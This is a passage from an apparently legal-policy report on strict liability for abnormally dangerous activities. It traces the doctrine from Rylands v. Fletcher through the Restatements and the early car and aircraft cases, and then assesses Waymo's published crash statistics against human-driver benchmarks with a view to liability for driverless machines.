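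The plaintiff won anyway, because Justice Blackburn held that someone who brings onto his land a thing likely to do harm if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". The House of Lords agreed in 1868, but Lord Cairns, whose opinion appears in Open Casebook's *Strict Liability (For Animals and Abnormally Dangerous Activities)*, tied the rule to a "non-natural" use of the land. The phrase is ambiguous, because if it means only that people built something, it covers houses as well as reservoirs. *Strict Liability for Abnormally Dangerous Activity*, a 1999 history and survey of the doctrine by the law professor Boston, explains that later English judges took Cairns to mean a use that was unusual for the place and brought extra danger to the neighbors.

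American courts disagreed about whether to follow *Rylands v. Fletcher*. In New York, a paper company's steam boiler exploded in 1864 and flew through several of a neighbor's buildings. In *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873), the state's highest court refused to hold two of the company's officers liable without proof of fault. "We must have factories, machinery, dams, canals and railroads," the court wrote, reasoning that the neighbor was compensated for the occasional accident by sharing in the general good they did. In New Hampshire, a pair of horses bolted when they saw a locomotive and broke a man's lamppost. Judge Doe ruled for the driver, who had been careful, and warned that under Blackburn's rule in *Rylands*, a man who lit a fire in his own hearth could be ruined if a spark from the chimney burned down the neighborhood.

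The torts scholar William Prosser later argued that such courts had misread *Rylands* as imposing liability whenever anything escaped and did damage. By the 1930s, Boston reports, close to half the states had nonetheless adopted the English rule in some form.

Blasting was much less controversial. Even the New York court that rejected *Rylands* approved an earlier ruling against a canal company whose gunpowder had thrown rocks against a house. The company had to pay without proof of carelessness because the flying rocks were the direct result of its blasting, whereas the owners of a boiler do not mean it to burst. This reasoning was harder to apply when an explosion shook a house without throwing anything at it. In *Exner v. Sherman Power Construction Co.* (1931), dynamite that a company was storing near houses, factories and a hotel blew up, killing three men and damaging a house more than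 900 feet away. Judge Augustus Hand, of the federal appeals court in New York, saw no reason to treat storage differently from blasting. He wrote that someone who carries on such a dangerous activity for business "becomes an insurer", however useful the activity is.

### The first two Restatement tests

*Exner* was one of a few cases behind the First Restatement's rule, which the American Law Institute published in 1938. Its drafter, Francis Bohlen, called the activities "ultrahazardous". An activity qualified if it necessarily involved a risk of serious harm that the utmost care could not eliminate, and if it was not a matter of common usage. His examples were blasting, handling explosives, oil wells that blow out and, at the time, flying. Ordinary driving did not qualify, partly because it was so common.

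Bohlen's requirement about care was stricter than the rule in his cases. The victims in those cases had not proved negligence, and the courts did not require them to. Bohlen required a risk that care could not remove, which is much harder to prove. A proper inspection of the ground would probably have saved Fletcher's mine, so *Rylands* itself might not have met the requirement, even though the test was derived from it.

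Prosser, who drafted the Second Restatement's version, had a different complaint. Bohlen had left out location, although judges cared a great deal about where an activity took place. Storing gasoline in open country is one thing, and burying a tank of it beside a family's well is another. Prosser renamed the activities "abnormally dangerous" and wanted an unsuitable location to be the main test. His advisers objected that nuclear fission is dangerous anywhere. He could not write a definition that covered both atomic energy and a water tank in the wrong place, so he listed six factors for a judge to weigh. In plain words, section 520, which the Institute published in 1977, directs the judge to consider:

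1. how likely the activity is to cause harm
2. how serious the harm is likely to be
3. whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk
4. how far the activity is from being in common usage
5. whether it is in an unsuitable place
6. whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

No factor is supposed to be decisive. A judge weighs them, so a jury may have little left to decide except causation and damages. Strict liability covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. If a truck full of dynamite explodes, its owner is liable without proof of fault, but if the truck runs over a cyclist and nothing explodes, the cyclist has to prove negligence.

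Prosser told the Institute's members in 1964 that he did "not like this section" because it was so indefinite, and Simons calls its test "spongy". Page Keeton, who later revised Prosser's treatise, thought it made results hard to predict and encouraged needless lawsuits. He also thought that weighing all six factors was much the same as deciding whether someone had been negligent.

Courts applying the same six factors in section 520 have disagreed about whether public fireworks displays are abnormally dangerous. The Washington Supreme Court held in 1991 that they are, and an Illinois appeals court held in 1998 that they are not. The courts agreed that the shows had been in suitable places, but disagreed about how dangerous and how common such displays are. The Washington court considered displays uncommon because few people put them on, while the Illinois court considered them common because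 many people watch them. The Washington court took the state's safety rules, including compulsory insurance of $1 million per show, as a sign that displays remain dangerous. The Illinois court replied that its own legislature had regulated fireworks without calling them ultrahazardous. Both readings are reasonable, and section 520 gives judges no rule for choosing between them.

### A gasoline trailer

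The best-known ruling that imposed strict liability under the six factors came from Washington State, which had adopted them from a draft. On November 22, 1967, Aaron Kuhlman was hauling gasoline through Olympia for the trucking company Pacific Intermountain Express. His trailer, which held 4,800 gallons, came loose on a downhill ramp and landed upside down on the road below. Carol House, who was 17, was driving home when her car ignited the spilled gasoline, and she died in the fire.

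In *Siegler v. Kuhlman*, the company answered the negligence claim with evidence that Kuhlman had checked the trailer before leaving, that mechanics had serviced it regularly, and that its main springs had broken under a stress no inspection could have predicted (Hale, 1972). The jury found for the defendants, but the Washington Supreme Court reversed the judgment. It said the judge should have told the jurors that they could infer negligence from the accident itself. It also held the defendants strictly liable, which left only the amount of damages for a new trial.

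Justice Hale gave two main reasons. The first was the danger of moving thousands of gallons of gasoline at highway speed, when a cigarette or a broken headlight could ignite a spill. He contrasted this with underground water mains, which the court had refused a year earlier to treat as abnormally dangerous. In his view, even a careful carrier could not protect the public from hidden flaws in the metal, defects in the road or the negligence of other people. The second reason was that a gasoline fire is likely to destroy the evidence of who was at fault, and Hale thought the person who had created the danger should bear the resulting difficulty of proof.

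The argument from lost evidence is weaker than it looks. Investigators recovered the broken springs, and the company still had its maintenance records, so the jury had a fair amount of evidence. Simons, like the Third Restatement's drafters, doubts the argument more generally. If evidence is missing, a court can let the jury infer carelessness or require the company to prove that it was careful. A company that could prove this would not have to pay, whereas under strict liability it would have to pay anyway.

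Justice Rosellini agreed with the result but wanted a narrower rule. He pointed out that a carrier can spread the loss among its customers. But he would not have held the company liable if a careless driver had hit the truck and caused the spill. That exception would matter a great deal on a busy road, where many accidents involve someone else's mistake.

### A leaking tank car

On January 9, 1979, workers at a railroad yard just south of Chicago noticed fluid gushing from a tank car. A week earlier, American Cyanamid had loaded the car in Louisiana with 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical used in plastics and acrylic fibers. The lid on the bottom outlet had broken, and it took two hours to stop the leak. The spill forced about 3,000 people to leave their homes temporarily, according to the trial court's opinion, *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid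 Co.* (N.D. Ill. 1987). State officials ordered Indiana Harbor Belt, the small railroad that ran the yard, to clean up the soil and water. The cleanup cost $981,022.75, and the railroad sued Cyanamid to recover the cost.

The trial judge held Cyanamid strictly liable. ELR's digest of the ruling, *Indiana Harbor Belt R.R. v. American Cyanamid Co* (1987), gives two of his reasons: the yard was next to homes, and the chemical was so dangerous that the risk was serious even if a spill was unlikely.

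The federal appeals court in Chicago reversed. Posner (1990), in *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co*, began with a balloonist who accidentally landed in a New York vegetable garden in the early 1800s. A crowd rushed in to rescue him and trampled the vegetables. He had not been careless, because nobody at the time could land a balloon precisely, yet he had to pay for the damage. Posner considered this the ideal case for strict liability because more care would not have helped, but the threat of paying could persuade a balloonist to fly somewhere else or less often.

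Posner thought the tank car was different. Acrylonitrile does not corrode valves, so the leak must have resulted from somebody's failure to maintain or inspect the car. The company that leased the car to Cyanamid, Cyanamid itself, the railroad that carried the car north, or Indiana Harbor Belt might have been at fault. Posner reasoned that the danger of a spill would be negligible if everyone looked after tank cars properly, and that the threat of negligence suits was enough to make them do so. Also, no fire had destroyed the evidence, as one had in *Siegler*.

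Indiana Harbor Belt had stressed how toxic acrylonitrile was. Posner answered that abnormal danger is a property "not of substances, but of activities", and that the activity here was shipping the chemical by rail through a populated area. Acrylonitrile ranked only 53rd on a list of 125 hazardous materials that railroads carried in large volumes. If its shipper were strictly liable, the shippers of the others would be too. Posner also doubted that anyone could afford to send all these materials around every city, and thought a railroad was better placed than a shipper to arrange it. He sent the case back for a trial on negligence.

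The two courts disagreed most sharply about other people's carelessness. The *Siegler* court treated the chance that a third party would be negligent as a reason for strict liability, because the trucking company's own care could not prevent it. The *Indiana Harbor* court treated the likelihood that somebody had been negligent as a reason against strict liability, because care could have prevented the accident. Posner's view disadvantages a victim who can't tell which of several companies was careless. But a court that accepted Hale's reasoning without Rosellini's exception could impose strict liability for almost anything that other people might handle badly.

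Sykes (2007) describes Posner's opinion as standard teaching material in torts courses, and judges still quote it. A federal court in Missouri quoted it in 2019, in litigation over the weedkiller dicamba.

### The Third Restatement's shorter test

The drafters of the Third Restatement criticized Posner for leaving out arguments from fairness, but they agreed with him that the care of everyone involved should count. Their section 20 replaces the six factors with two conditions, and an activity must meet both:

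- It creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone concerned takes reasonable care.
- It is not in common usage.

Location is no longer a separate factor in the test, although it still affects how great the risk is. A thousand pounds of dynamite poses a highly significant risk beside a school, but perhaps not in the middle of a desert.

The drafters also dropped the activity's value to the community as a factor. At the 1964 meeting, Professor Fleming feared that it could be used to destroy the whole purpose of strict liability. Keeton moved to delete it, arguing that the doctrine was meant to make useful enterprises pay for the injuries they cause. Value already matters in deciding negligence, since carrying on an activity that is not worth its risks is negligent. If an activity is worth its risks, its usefulness is a reason to let it continue, but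 doesn't explain why the person next door should bear the cost. Prosser had answered that the cases left him no choice, since courts in Pennsylvania and Texas were exempting coal mines and oil wells from strict liability because of their importance.

The later cases suggest that courts could do without the factor. Boston found that judges usually dealt with it in one sentence, often without evidence, and that it rarely if ever determined the outcome. For example, one Kansas federal court simply noted that making metal aircraft parts was indispensable to the economy of Wichita.

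The new test excludes any activity in common usage, whereas under the six factors a common activity could in principle still qualify if it was dangerous enough. The drafters defend this exclusion mainly with the same point about shared risks that they make about ordinary driving. They add that when an activity becomes normal, this tends to settle doubts about whether anyone should do it at all.

Under the Second Restatement, a victim's ordinary carelessness usually had no effect on a strict liability claim, while someone who knowingly accepted the danger recovered nothing. Under the Third, the victim's share of responsibility reduces the award in both situations. But there is no strict liability toward people who came close to the activity to get some benefit from it, as Simons explains, so the rule protects a passer-by better than a customer.

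Most American courts still start from the Second Restatement's six factors. A Restatement changes the law only in states whose courts or legislatures adopt it, and many states had adopted the 1977 version long before the Third Restatement appeared. In an appeal on the Washington Courts website, for example, the injured man based his strict liability claims on sections 519 and 520 of the Second Restatement, and the parties disputed whether the trial judge had been right to dismiss them. The two tests differ less than they seem to, because many courts had already made one of the six factors a requirement.

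### What usually qualifies

That factor is whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk. Boston reviewed roughly 100 decisions from about 35 years and found that plaintiffs rarely won, usually because the judge thought careful people could carry on the activity safely and negligence law could deal with any accidents. The survey ends in 1999 and does not count settlements, but it is large enough to show the pattern. The table gives some of the rulings he discusses.

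| Activity | Court | Abnormally dangerous? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing 80,000 pounds of explosives in a suburb | Alaska, 1978 | Yes | Homes had spread toward the site |
| Holding back billions of gallons of phosphate slime | Florida, 1975 | Yes | The earth walls could break despite the best care |
| Disposing of mercury waste | New Jersey, 1983 | Yes | Nobody can safely dump mercury on land or in water |
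| Crop dusting | Washington, 1977 | Yes | Nobody can fully control where the spray drifts |
| Piping natural gas under streets | Washington, 1984 | No | Care and safety rules remove the high risk |
| Running high-voltage power lines | Wisconsin, 1999 | No | Care can keep the risk small |
| Target shooting | Illinois, 1995 | No | Care can virtually eliminate the risk |
| Delivering sulfuric acid by truck | California, 1991 | No | Proper handling makes it safe |

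Blasting is the activity courts are most likely to treat as abnormally dangerous. Toxic waste disposal often qualifies when the waste will reach other people's land or water, though a Wisconsin court declined to hold companies strictly liable for chemicals they had left in a town landfill. Guns, power lines and gas pipes usually do not qualify, even though they kill people. Most transport does not qualify either. *Siegler* is an exception that other states have been slow to follow.

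Many judges consider care sufficient if it reduces the risk to a tolerable level. They also point out, as Henderson does, that the duty of care rises with the danger. In the Washington gas case, rules required the company to inspect for leaks, control corrosion and add an odor to the gas, and the court took them as evidence that pipelines could be safe. An activity with detailed safety regulations may therefore be less likely to attract strict liability.

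Under the same approach, a victim's strict liability claim fails if her expert testifies that a simple precaution would have prevented the accident, though that testimony would help her prove negligence. In the California case in the table, a truck driver pumped sulfuric acid into the wrong tank at a waste plant, and the reaction released toxic gas. One of the injured man's own experts agreed that the acid was not dangerous if people handled it properly, and the appeals court upheld the trial judge's refusal to let the jury consider strict liability. Boston complains that plaintiffs must in effect prove that they cannot prove negligence. The Second Restatement does not demand that, since its comments require only that some risk remain after reasonable care.

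If the risk remains, Boston thinks a court should always impose strict liability, because otherwise nobody would be liable for the harm. But courts already accept that result for ordinary driving, which causes some accidents that care cannot prevent and is exempt from strict liability because it is common. Under the Third Restatement, they would have to accept it for any other activity in common usage.

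### What counts as "the activity"

Before judges can ask whether care makes an activity safe, they have to decide what the activity is, and that decision often settles the case. In *Smith v. Weaver* (1995), people who had bought land with a leaking gasoline tank under it asked a Pennsylvania court to consider whether leaking tanks were abnormally dangerous. The court said the activity was storing gasoline underground, and the leak was its result. Careful people can store gasoline underground safely, so the buyers lost this claim. Three years later the same court applied the same reasoning to a pesticide that had leaked in a barn and killed several dairy cows.

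New Jersey's highest court has taken the opposite approach. In the mercury case, it focused on the dumping of the waste, and no amount of care helps once the mercury is in the creek. In a later case, it said much the same about radium waste on a city lot. If it had asked whether a factory can manage mercury or radium safely, it might well have found that careful firms can.

A federal judge in Virginia explained in 1991 that if victims could describe an activity so narrowly that the description included the defendant's mistake, every negligent act would become abnormally dangerous. Driving a car can be reasonably safe, for example, but driving too fast can be made safe only by slowing down. If the description is very broad, such as "using chemicals" or "building things", a judge will hardly ever impose strict liability, because few people would call those activities abnormally dangerous.

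A better description of the activity would probably cover what the company chose to do before anything went wrong, including where and at what scale. In *Siegler*, that would be hauling thousands of gallons of gasoline on public highways, and in *Indiana Harbor*, sending a toxic chemical by rail through Chicago. By this standard, Trudy Perez could ask a court to consider whether running delivery robots on a crowded campus is abnormally dangerous, but not whether backing a robot into a pedestrian is.

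## How courts treated the first cars and aircraft

When cars and aircraft were new, American judges had to choose between negligence and strict liability, much the same choice that driverless machines now raise. They applied negligence to cars almost from the start. Many states first imposed strict liability for damage that aircraft did on the ground, but most of them later switched to negligence too. Some of the judges' reasons apply to driverless machines better than others.

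### Cars and their drivers

In September 1905, a speeding car killed a boy named Branch Lewis Jr. as he crossed a street in Atlanta, according to his mother's lawsuit. The driver, Percy Pybus, was 19 and had no license. Mrs. Lewis sued the car's owner and the men who ran the garage where he kept it. In *Lewis v. Amorous* (1907), before the Georgia Court of Appeals, her lawyers compared cars to ferocious animals. The common law has long held people strictly liable for harm done by wild animals they keep, or by their domestic animals if they know them to be vicious.

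Judge Powell rejected the comparison. He wrote that people should fear "the ferocity of those who drive" cars, which were usually harmless until a human being intervened. Pybus was old enough to answer for his own driving, and a criminal court had already convicted him of involuntary manslaughter. The owner and the garage were too remote from the death to be liable.

Three years later, the Wisconsin Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Steffen v. McNaughton* (1910). John McNaughton's chauffeur had taken the car home for lunch, as he had done about ten times before without asking, and a woman died in an accident on one such trip. The court refused to class cars with locomotives, ferocious animals and dynamite. It reasoned that people could control a car as easily as any other vehicle in common use, and that the danger usually came from reckless drivers. McNaughton was not liable for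 the chauffeur's driving either, because the lunch trip was not part of the job.

These rulings are narrower than they sound, because both courts assumed that the driver had been careless and the dispute was only over whether the owner should pay too. Neither court had to decide who bears the loss when a careful driver hits someone. The line between driver and machine was also less clear than the judges suggested, since a locomotive has a driver too and does no harm until somebody starts it.

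The reasoning is even weaker for a driverless car. When a robotaxi hits a pedestrian, there may be no reckless person at the scene, and the machine has moved by itself, as an animal does. A plaintiff could therefore use Judge Powell's argument to support strict liability. The company could reply that the engineers who designed the software and the managers who released it are still responsible, and that negligence and product liability already apply to them. The old car cases are poor authority against strict liability for driverless cars, but they don't give a court a reason to adopt it.

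### Making the owner answer for the driver

A minority of judges thought that anyone who lends out a car should be liable for harm the driver causes. In Gloversville, New York, a chauffeur on a pleasure trip with friends drove his employer's car into a carriage standing at the roadside and injured the carriage driver. In *Ingraham v. Stockamore*, Justice Spencer upheld the verdict against the car's owner, who had consented to the trip. He pointed out that the state required owners to register their cars and chauffeurs to wear badges, and had never imposed such rules on other road users. He concluded that the legislature considered cars dangerous, and that if no existing rule suited them, the court had to make one.

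In *S. Cotton Oil Co. v. Anderson* (1920), the Florida Supreme Court treated the car as a "dangerous instrumentality", which made an owner who lets someone else drive liable for that person's negligence. A cotton oil company's cashier had hit Louis Anderson's motorcycle in Pensacola while using the company car to run an errand for a young woman. The majority upheld a $7,500 verdict against the company, although the errand had nothing to do with its business. The court accepted that a car in a garage is almost harmless, but thought that what mattered was how dangerous it was on the road.

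The Florida judges also had newer accident figures than those in a textbook on motoring law, which had called cars safe partly because they caused only five of the 3,482 deaths reported to Chicago's coroner in 1905. In 1919 cars killed 420 people in Cook County, which includes Chicago, more than trains and streetcars combined. Later editions of the textbook kept the conclusion but left out the 1905 figures. Two Florida justices dissented, partly because they thought only the legislature should place such a burden on car owners.

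The doctrine is still part of Florida law, and the state's courts have applied it to golf carts, so it might one day cover delivery robots. But the owner pays only if the person operating the machine was negligent. The doctrine therefore would not help someone injured by a robot with no human operator, unless the law treats the software as a driver, as Widen and Koopman propose.

### Strict liability for aircraft

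Lawmakers were more worried about aircraft than about cars. In 1922 a national body that drafts model laws for the states proposed an act making an aircraft's owner "absolutely liable" for injury and damage on the ground. A pilot who did not own the plane was liable only for negligence. Twenty-three states adopted the act, though not all of them kept the liability rule. Others chose negligence or a mixture of the two, according to Hearne's *The Liability of an Aviator for Damage to Persons and Property*.

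The act did not give passengers the same protection. In *Rodgers v. Erickson Air-Crane Co* (1999), Judge Quillen suggests that the drafters probably thought flying was so dangerous that anyone who boarded an aircraft accepted the risk of a crash.

The case for the rule became clearest after three airliners crashed in Elizabeth, New Jersey, between December 1951 and February 1952. Two of the airlines argued that the state's version of the act was unconstitutional. Judge Hartshorne of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey upheld it in *Prentiss v. Nat'l Airlines, Inc.* (1953). When the airlines pointed out that cars killed many more people in the area than planes did, he answered that there were also vastly more cars. He cited one estimate that plaintiffs could find provable evidence of the cause in fewer than 20% of aviation accidents, and another that a plaintiff could have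 established liability in about 34% of the fatal accidents in 1939. He reasoned that without the statute, most innocent victims on the ground would recover nothing.

The Second Restatement also favored strict liability. Section 520A makes the operator liable for damage on the ground even if the operator used "the utmost care", and the owner is liable too if the owner authorized the flight. But courts had been moving away from strict liability for years. In *Wood v. United Air Lines, Inc* (1961), for example, a New York judge declined to follow older rulings that had assumed flying was extrahazardous, including the one about the balloonist in the vegetable garden.

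### The plane on Crosby's garage

On December 19, 1984, a small plane ran out of fuel near Seattle and came down on the roof of Douglas Crosby's garage, causing $3,199.89 of damage. The plane's owner, Cox Aircraft, had recently had the piston engine converted to a turbine, and federal regulators had not yet certified the fuel system. Cox and the pilot blamed a faulty valve that another company had supplied.

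The trial judge in *Crosby v. Cox Aircraft Company* held Cox and the pilot strictly liable. In 1987, a five-justice majority of the Washington Supreme Court reversed that ruling and sent the case back for a trial on negligence. The majority found no case that relied on section 520A, and only six states whose statutes still imposed strict liability for ground damage. Applying the Restatement's six factors for abnormally dangerous activities, they reasoned that flying was far safer than driving and that, although a crash could do great harm, regulation and better technology allowed careful people to reduce the risk sufficiently. They also considered aviation to be in common usage, suitable over cities and valuable to the community. The justices added that passengers have to prove negligence, though passengers face at least as much danger as people on the ground.

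One weakness in this argument is that comparing flying with driving shows which is safer for the traveler, but doesn't measure the danger to someone living under a flight path. Justice Brachtenbach, in a dissent in *Crosby v. Cox Aircraft Company* that three colleagues joined, added that the airlines' record made flying look safer than it was for planes like Cox's. General aviation, which covers most private flying, had an accident rate more than six and a half times that of scheduled airlines, and the rate had hardly fallen between 1980 and 1984.

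Brachtenbach thought it absurd that Washington law held a wine seller liable without fault when a glass shattered in a customer's hand, but required a homeowner to prove negligence when a plane landed on his house. He also objected to the cost of litigation. To recover $3,199.89, Crosby would have to prove negligence while Cox and the valve's supplier fought each other, probably with expert witnesses on each side. The majority answered that a jury may sometimes infer negligence from the accident itself. Brachtenbach noted that the textbook the majority cited for this also called the inference "notoriously unsuccessful in airline crash cases".

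Many people hurt by delivery robots would face the same problem as Crosby, because a sprained wrist or a broken pair of glasses is rarely worth a lawsuit that needs a software expert.

The dissent also relied on the history of section 520A. An early draft required proof of intent or negligence unless the flight was abnormally dangerous, but nine of the thirteen advisers wanted to keep strict liability, and the Institute eventually agreed. The drafters knew aviation had become much safer, but they still thought people on the ground deserved protection because they could not choose to live somewhere planes would never crash. That reason applies quite strongly to driverless taxis that go everywhere in a city, but less strongly to a robot that stays on one campus.

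After *Crosby*, an important question for robots is which machines' safety record counts. Crosby's lawyers argued that test flights, at least, should be subject to strict liability. The majority refused because federal rules covered the design and testing of new aircraft in detail. A company trying out a new kind of humanoid might want a court to consider the record of robots in general, even if much of that record came from machines behind factory fences. But federal regulators do not certify humanoids or delivery robots the way they certify aircraft, so the company would have a weaker argument than Cox had. Driverless taxis have also served the public for far fewer years than aviation had by 1987.

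As with fireworks, judges have used safety rules to argue both for and against strict liability. The Florida court took the licensing of cars as a sign of danger, while the Washington court took the regulation of aircraft as a sign that care could make them safe. Detailed rules for delivery robots could therefore help either side.

The strict rule for aircraft survives, with some differences in wording, in the Delaware Code's *Damage on land; liability*, the Hawaii Revised Statutes, the New Jersey Statutes and the Vermont Statutes' *Liability of owner of aircraft for injuries* (2025). In *Rodgers*, wind from a helicopter's blades allegedly tipped over a piece of equipment with a worker standing on it. Quillen let the worker's strict liability claim proceed under Delaware's 1923 statute but suggested that the legislature consider repealing it. A strict liability statute for robots may likewise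 outlast the conditions that justified it.

### Does strict liability fade as machines become safer?

The history of aircraft suggests that strict liability suits a machine while it is dangerous and rare, and gradually falls out of use as the machine becomes safe and common. Gifford (2018), in *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions*, traces how American injury law has responded to new machines since the early 1800s, but most of his examples do not fit that pattern. The table compares them with aircraft.

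| Machine | Change in the law | What was happening to the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Locomotives | Negligence replaced strict liability between about 1820 and 1870 | Injuries became more severe and probably more frequent |
| Factory machinery | 43 states adopted workers' compensation between 1911 and 1921 | Injuries had increased |
| Cars | Negligence stayed, but more than two dozen states had some form of no-fault system by 1976 | The death rate rose by 500% between 1913 and 1931 |
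| Aircraft | Most states came to require negligence for damage on the ground | Flying became much safer |

Strict liability for locomotives faded as the machines did more harm. Gifford argues that this happened because severe injuries threatened railroads with very large claims, and judges thought the railroads too useful to burden in this way. The evidence for the earlier strict rule is thin, because few injured people sued before the railroads came. The historian Gary Schwartz also found that courts in California and New Hampshire were often generous to people injured by railroads and other new industries. Gifford replies that Schwartz's study left out the main commercial states, such as New York and Massachusetts.

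Product liability doesn't fit the pattern either. Courts began to adopt strict product liability in the 1960s, when mass production had made it hard for consumers to prove negligence. Judges and legislators began to cut it back in the 1980s, largely because manufacturers persuaded them that it was driving useful products off the market.

What insurers pay can also differ from what the formal rule requires. Gifford cites a 1970 study by H. Laurence Ross, which found that insurance adjusters paid something to most car accident claimants who could prove a financial loss, even when fault was doubtful. If robot companies' insurers did the same, the choice between negligence and strict liability would matter less for minor injuries than for serious ones.

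Gifford thinks four factors drive these changes: how often a new technology injures people, how badly, how hard it is to prove a claim, and how useful the technology is. The model explains past changes better than it predicts new ones. As he concedes, more injuries can lead lawmakers or judges to make claims easier, as lawmakers did for factory workers, or harder, as judges did for people hurt by trains.

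Gifford expects driverless cars to have far fewer accidents, but he thinks it will be harder to prove who caused them. He predicts a system like workers' compensation. If he is right, cars would become subject to liability without fault as they became safer, the reverse of what happened with aircraft. He thinks Congress would have to enact the system, and he expects fierce opposition from plaintiffs' lawyers, who have fought such schemes for half a century. No state has adopted a no-fault system for ordinary car accidents since 1976.

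## How dangerous the machines are when care is taken

Gifford predicts that driverless cars will have far fewer accidents than human drivers, and the record of the largest American robotaxi company so far fits that prediction. There is too little data on most other autonomous machines to tell how dangerous they are. No study directly measures the risk that remains when everyone takes reasonable care, and crash statistics will usually overstate it because they include accidents that such care would have prevented.

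### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, publishes more data than any of its rivals. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers as follows:

1. It counts its own crashes, whoever was at fault, from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency.
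2. It works out a human crash rate for the same areas from police records and state estimates of miles driven, leaving out freeways.
3. It adjusts that rate to match where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes.
4. For injury crashes, it raises the human rate to allow for the 32% that, by NHTSA's estimate, nobody reports to the police.

The table shows how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts in the first two rows follow from the rates and differences that Waymo publishes.

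| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury at an intersection, between vehicles | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury in a rear-end collision | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Injury involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. The true reduction is probably between about 79% and 85% for injury crashes, based on 183 crashes, and at least 85% for serious crashes, based on only three.

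Rear-end collisions improved least and make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The figure includes both crashes in which a Waymo hit the car in front and those in which another car hit the Waymo. It therefore doesn't show whether Koopman and Widen are right to worry about robotaxis that brake for no visible reason, although any extra crashes from such braking have not been enough to push the total above the human level.

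The more serious doubts are about whether the comparison is fair. Waymo employees wrote the main studies behind it, though they published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, and Waymo releases the data so that others can repeat the calculation. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes the two papers. In 2024, Kusano and colleagues reported an 80% reduction in injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, and in 2025 they broke the crashes down by type over 56.7 million miles.

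Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the human rate would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.56, and Waymo's reduction would still be 74%. Robotaxis often travel empty, so the reduction could partly reflect having fewer people on board to hurt. But airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and they went off in Waymo's own cars 95% less often than in human-driven ones.

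The benchmark covers everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo says it cannot easily calculate a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive. The figures therefore show that Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers overall, but not how they compare with attentive, sober drivers.

The results also apply only to the conditions in which the cars have driven. Quartz (2026) notes that they use only city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and Waymo says that none of the five areas gets much snow. The company's freeway driving is too recent and too limited to compare.

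### What outsiders have found

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that car insurers fund. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how IIHS researchers reviewed the crash reports that robotaxi companies filed from 2021 to 2024. After removing duplicates and incidents that were not really crashes, they judged that an ordinary person would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 to the police.

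Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers in the same places, and in 81% fewer injury crashes, which is very close to Waymo's own figure. For all police-reportable crashes, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven too few miles for the result to mean much. Someone at IIHS had to decide which crashes counted, and a stricter or looser standard might have produced a somewhat different total.

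Insurance claims are a closer measure of what a company may have to pay, since people usually claim against whoever they blame. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of 25.3 million driverless miles. Engadget's *Waymo's driverless cars are apparently an insurance company's dream* calls this a "non-paid partnership". Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the human baseline, which, according to Waymo (2024), came from over 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. *Do autonomous vehicles outperform latest generation human driven vehicles* reports reductions of 86% and 90% against cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have newer safety features.

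These percentages are based on only nine property damage claims and two injury claims. Insurance-Canada.ca reported that both injury claims were still open. Human drivers would have had about 25 injury claims over the same distance. With only two claims for the autonomous vehicles, the true reduction in injury claims could be anywhere from roughly 70% to 99%.

In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, the transport researchers Chen and Shladover (2024) also pointed out that an earlier Swiss Re study, which covered 3.8 million miles, relied on an estimate of how far the insured people drove, which could have been wrong. To erase the 92% reduction found in the later study, Swiss Re would have to have overstated the human claim rate about twelvefold.

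### What the miles driven so far can show about deaths

The United States has had between 1.1 and 1.4 road deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At a rounded rate of one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would be involved in about 2.7 deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles, and in more than 1,000 injury crashes. With so few expected deaths, Waymo's death rate is much harder to judge than its injury rate, and Geistfeld's testing requirement would face the same difficulty.

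Suppose a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers covered 271 million miles. It would have a 7% chance of getting through them without a single death, so even a perfect record would fall just short of the usual 95% standard of proof. Each death raises the distance needed:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to be 95% confident that the rate is below one per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 million |
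| 1 | 474 million |
| 2 | 630 million |
| 3 | 775 million |

Waymo's record is not perfect if every crash counts, and the company's other comparisons do count every crash. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco set off a pile-up that killed one person and injured seven, and the vehicles involved included an empty Waymo stopped at a traffic light (NBC Bay Area). In August 2026, a driver in Dallas hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of another empty Waymo, and the pedestrian died (Alvarez 2026, *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*). Neither death looks like Waymo's fault, but leaving such crashes out would be fair only if the human figures also left out deaths that the other driver caused, and they do not.

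Deaths alone therefore cannot yet show that Waymo is less deadly than human drivers. It probably is, because it has 95% fewer serious crashes, and those few would have to be exceptionally lethal to kill as many people. This is still an inference, since if all three of Waymo's serious crashes had been fatal, its death rate would be about the same as the human one.

If the true rate were a fifth of the human rate, a billion miles would probably be enough to show that the cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo drove nearly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace it would reach a billion in about 2030. By then its cars will be running different software from the version that drove the first 271 million miles.

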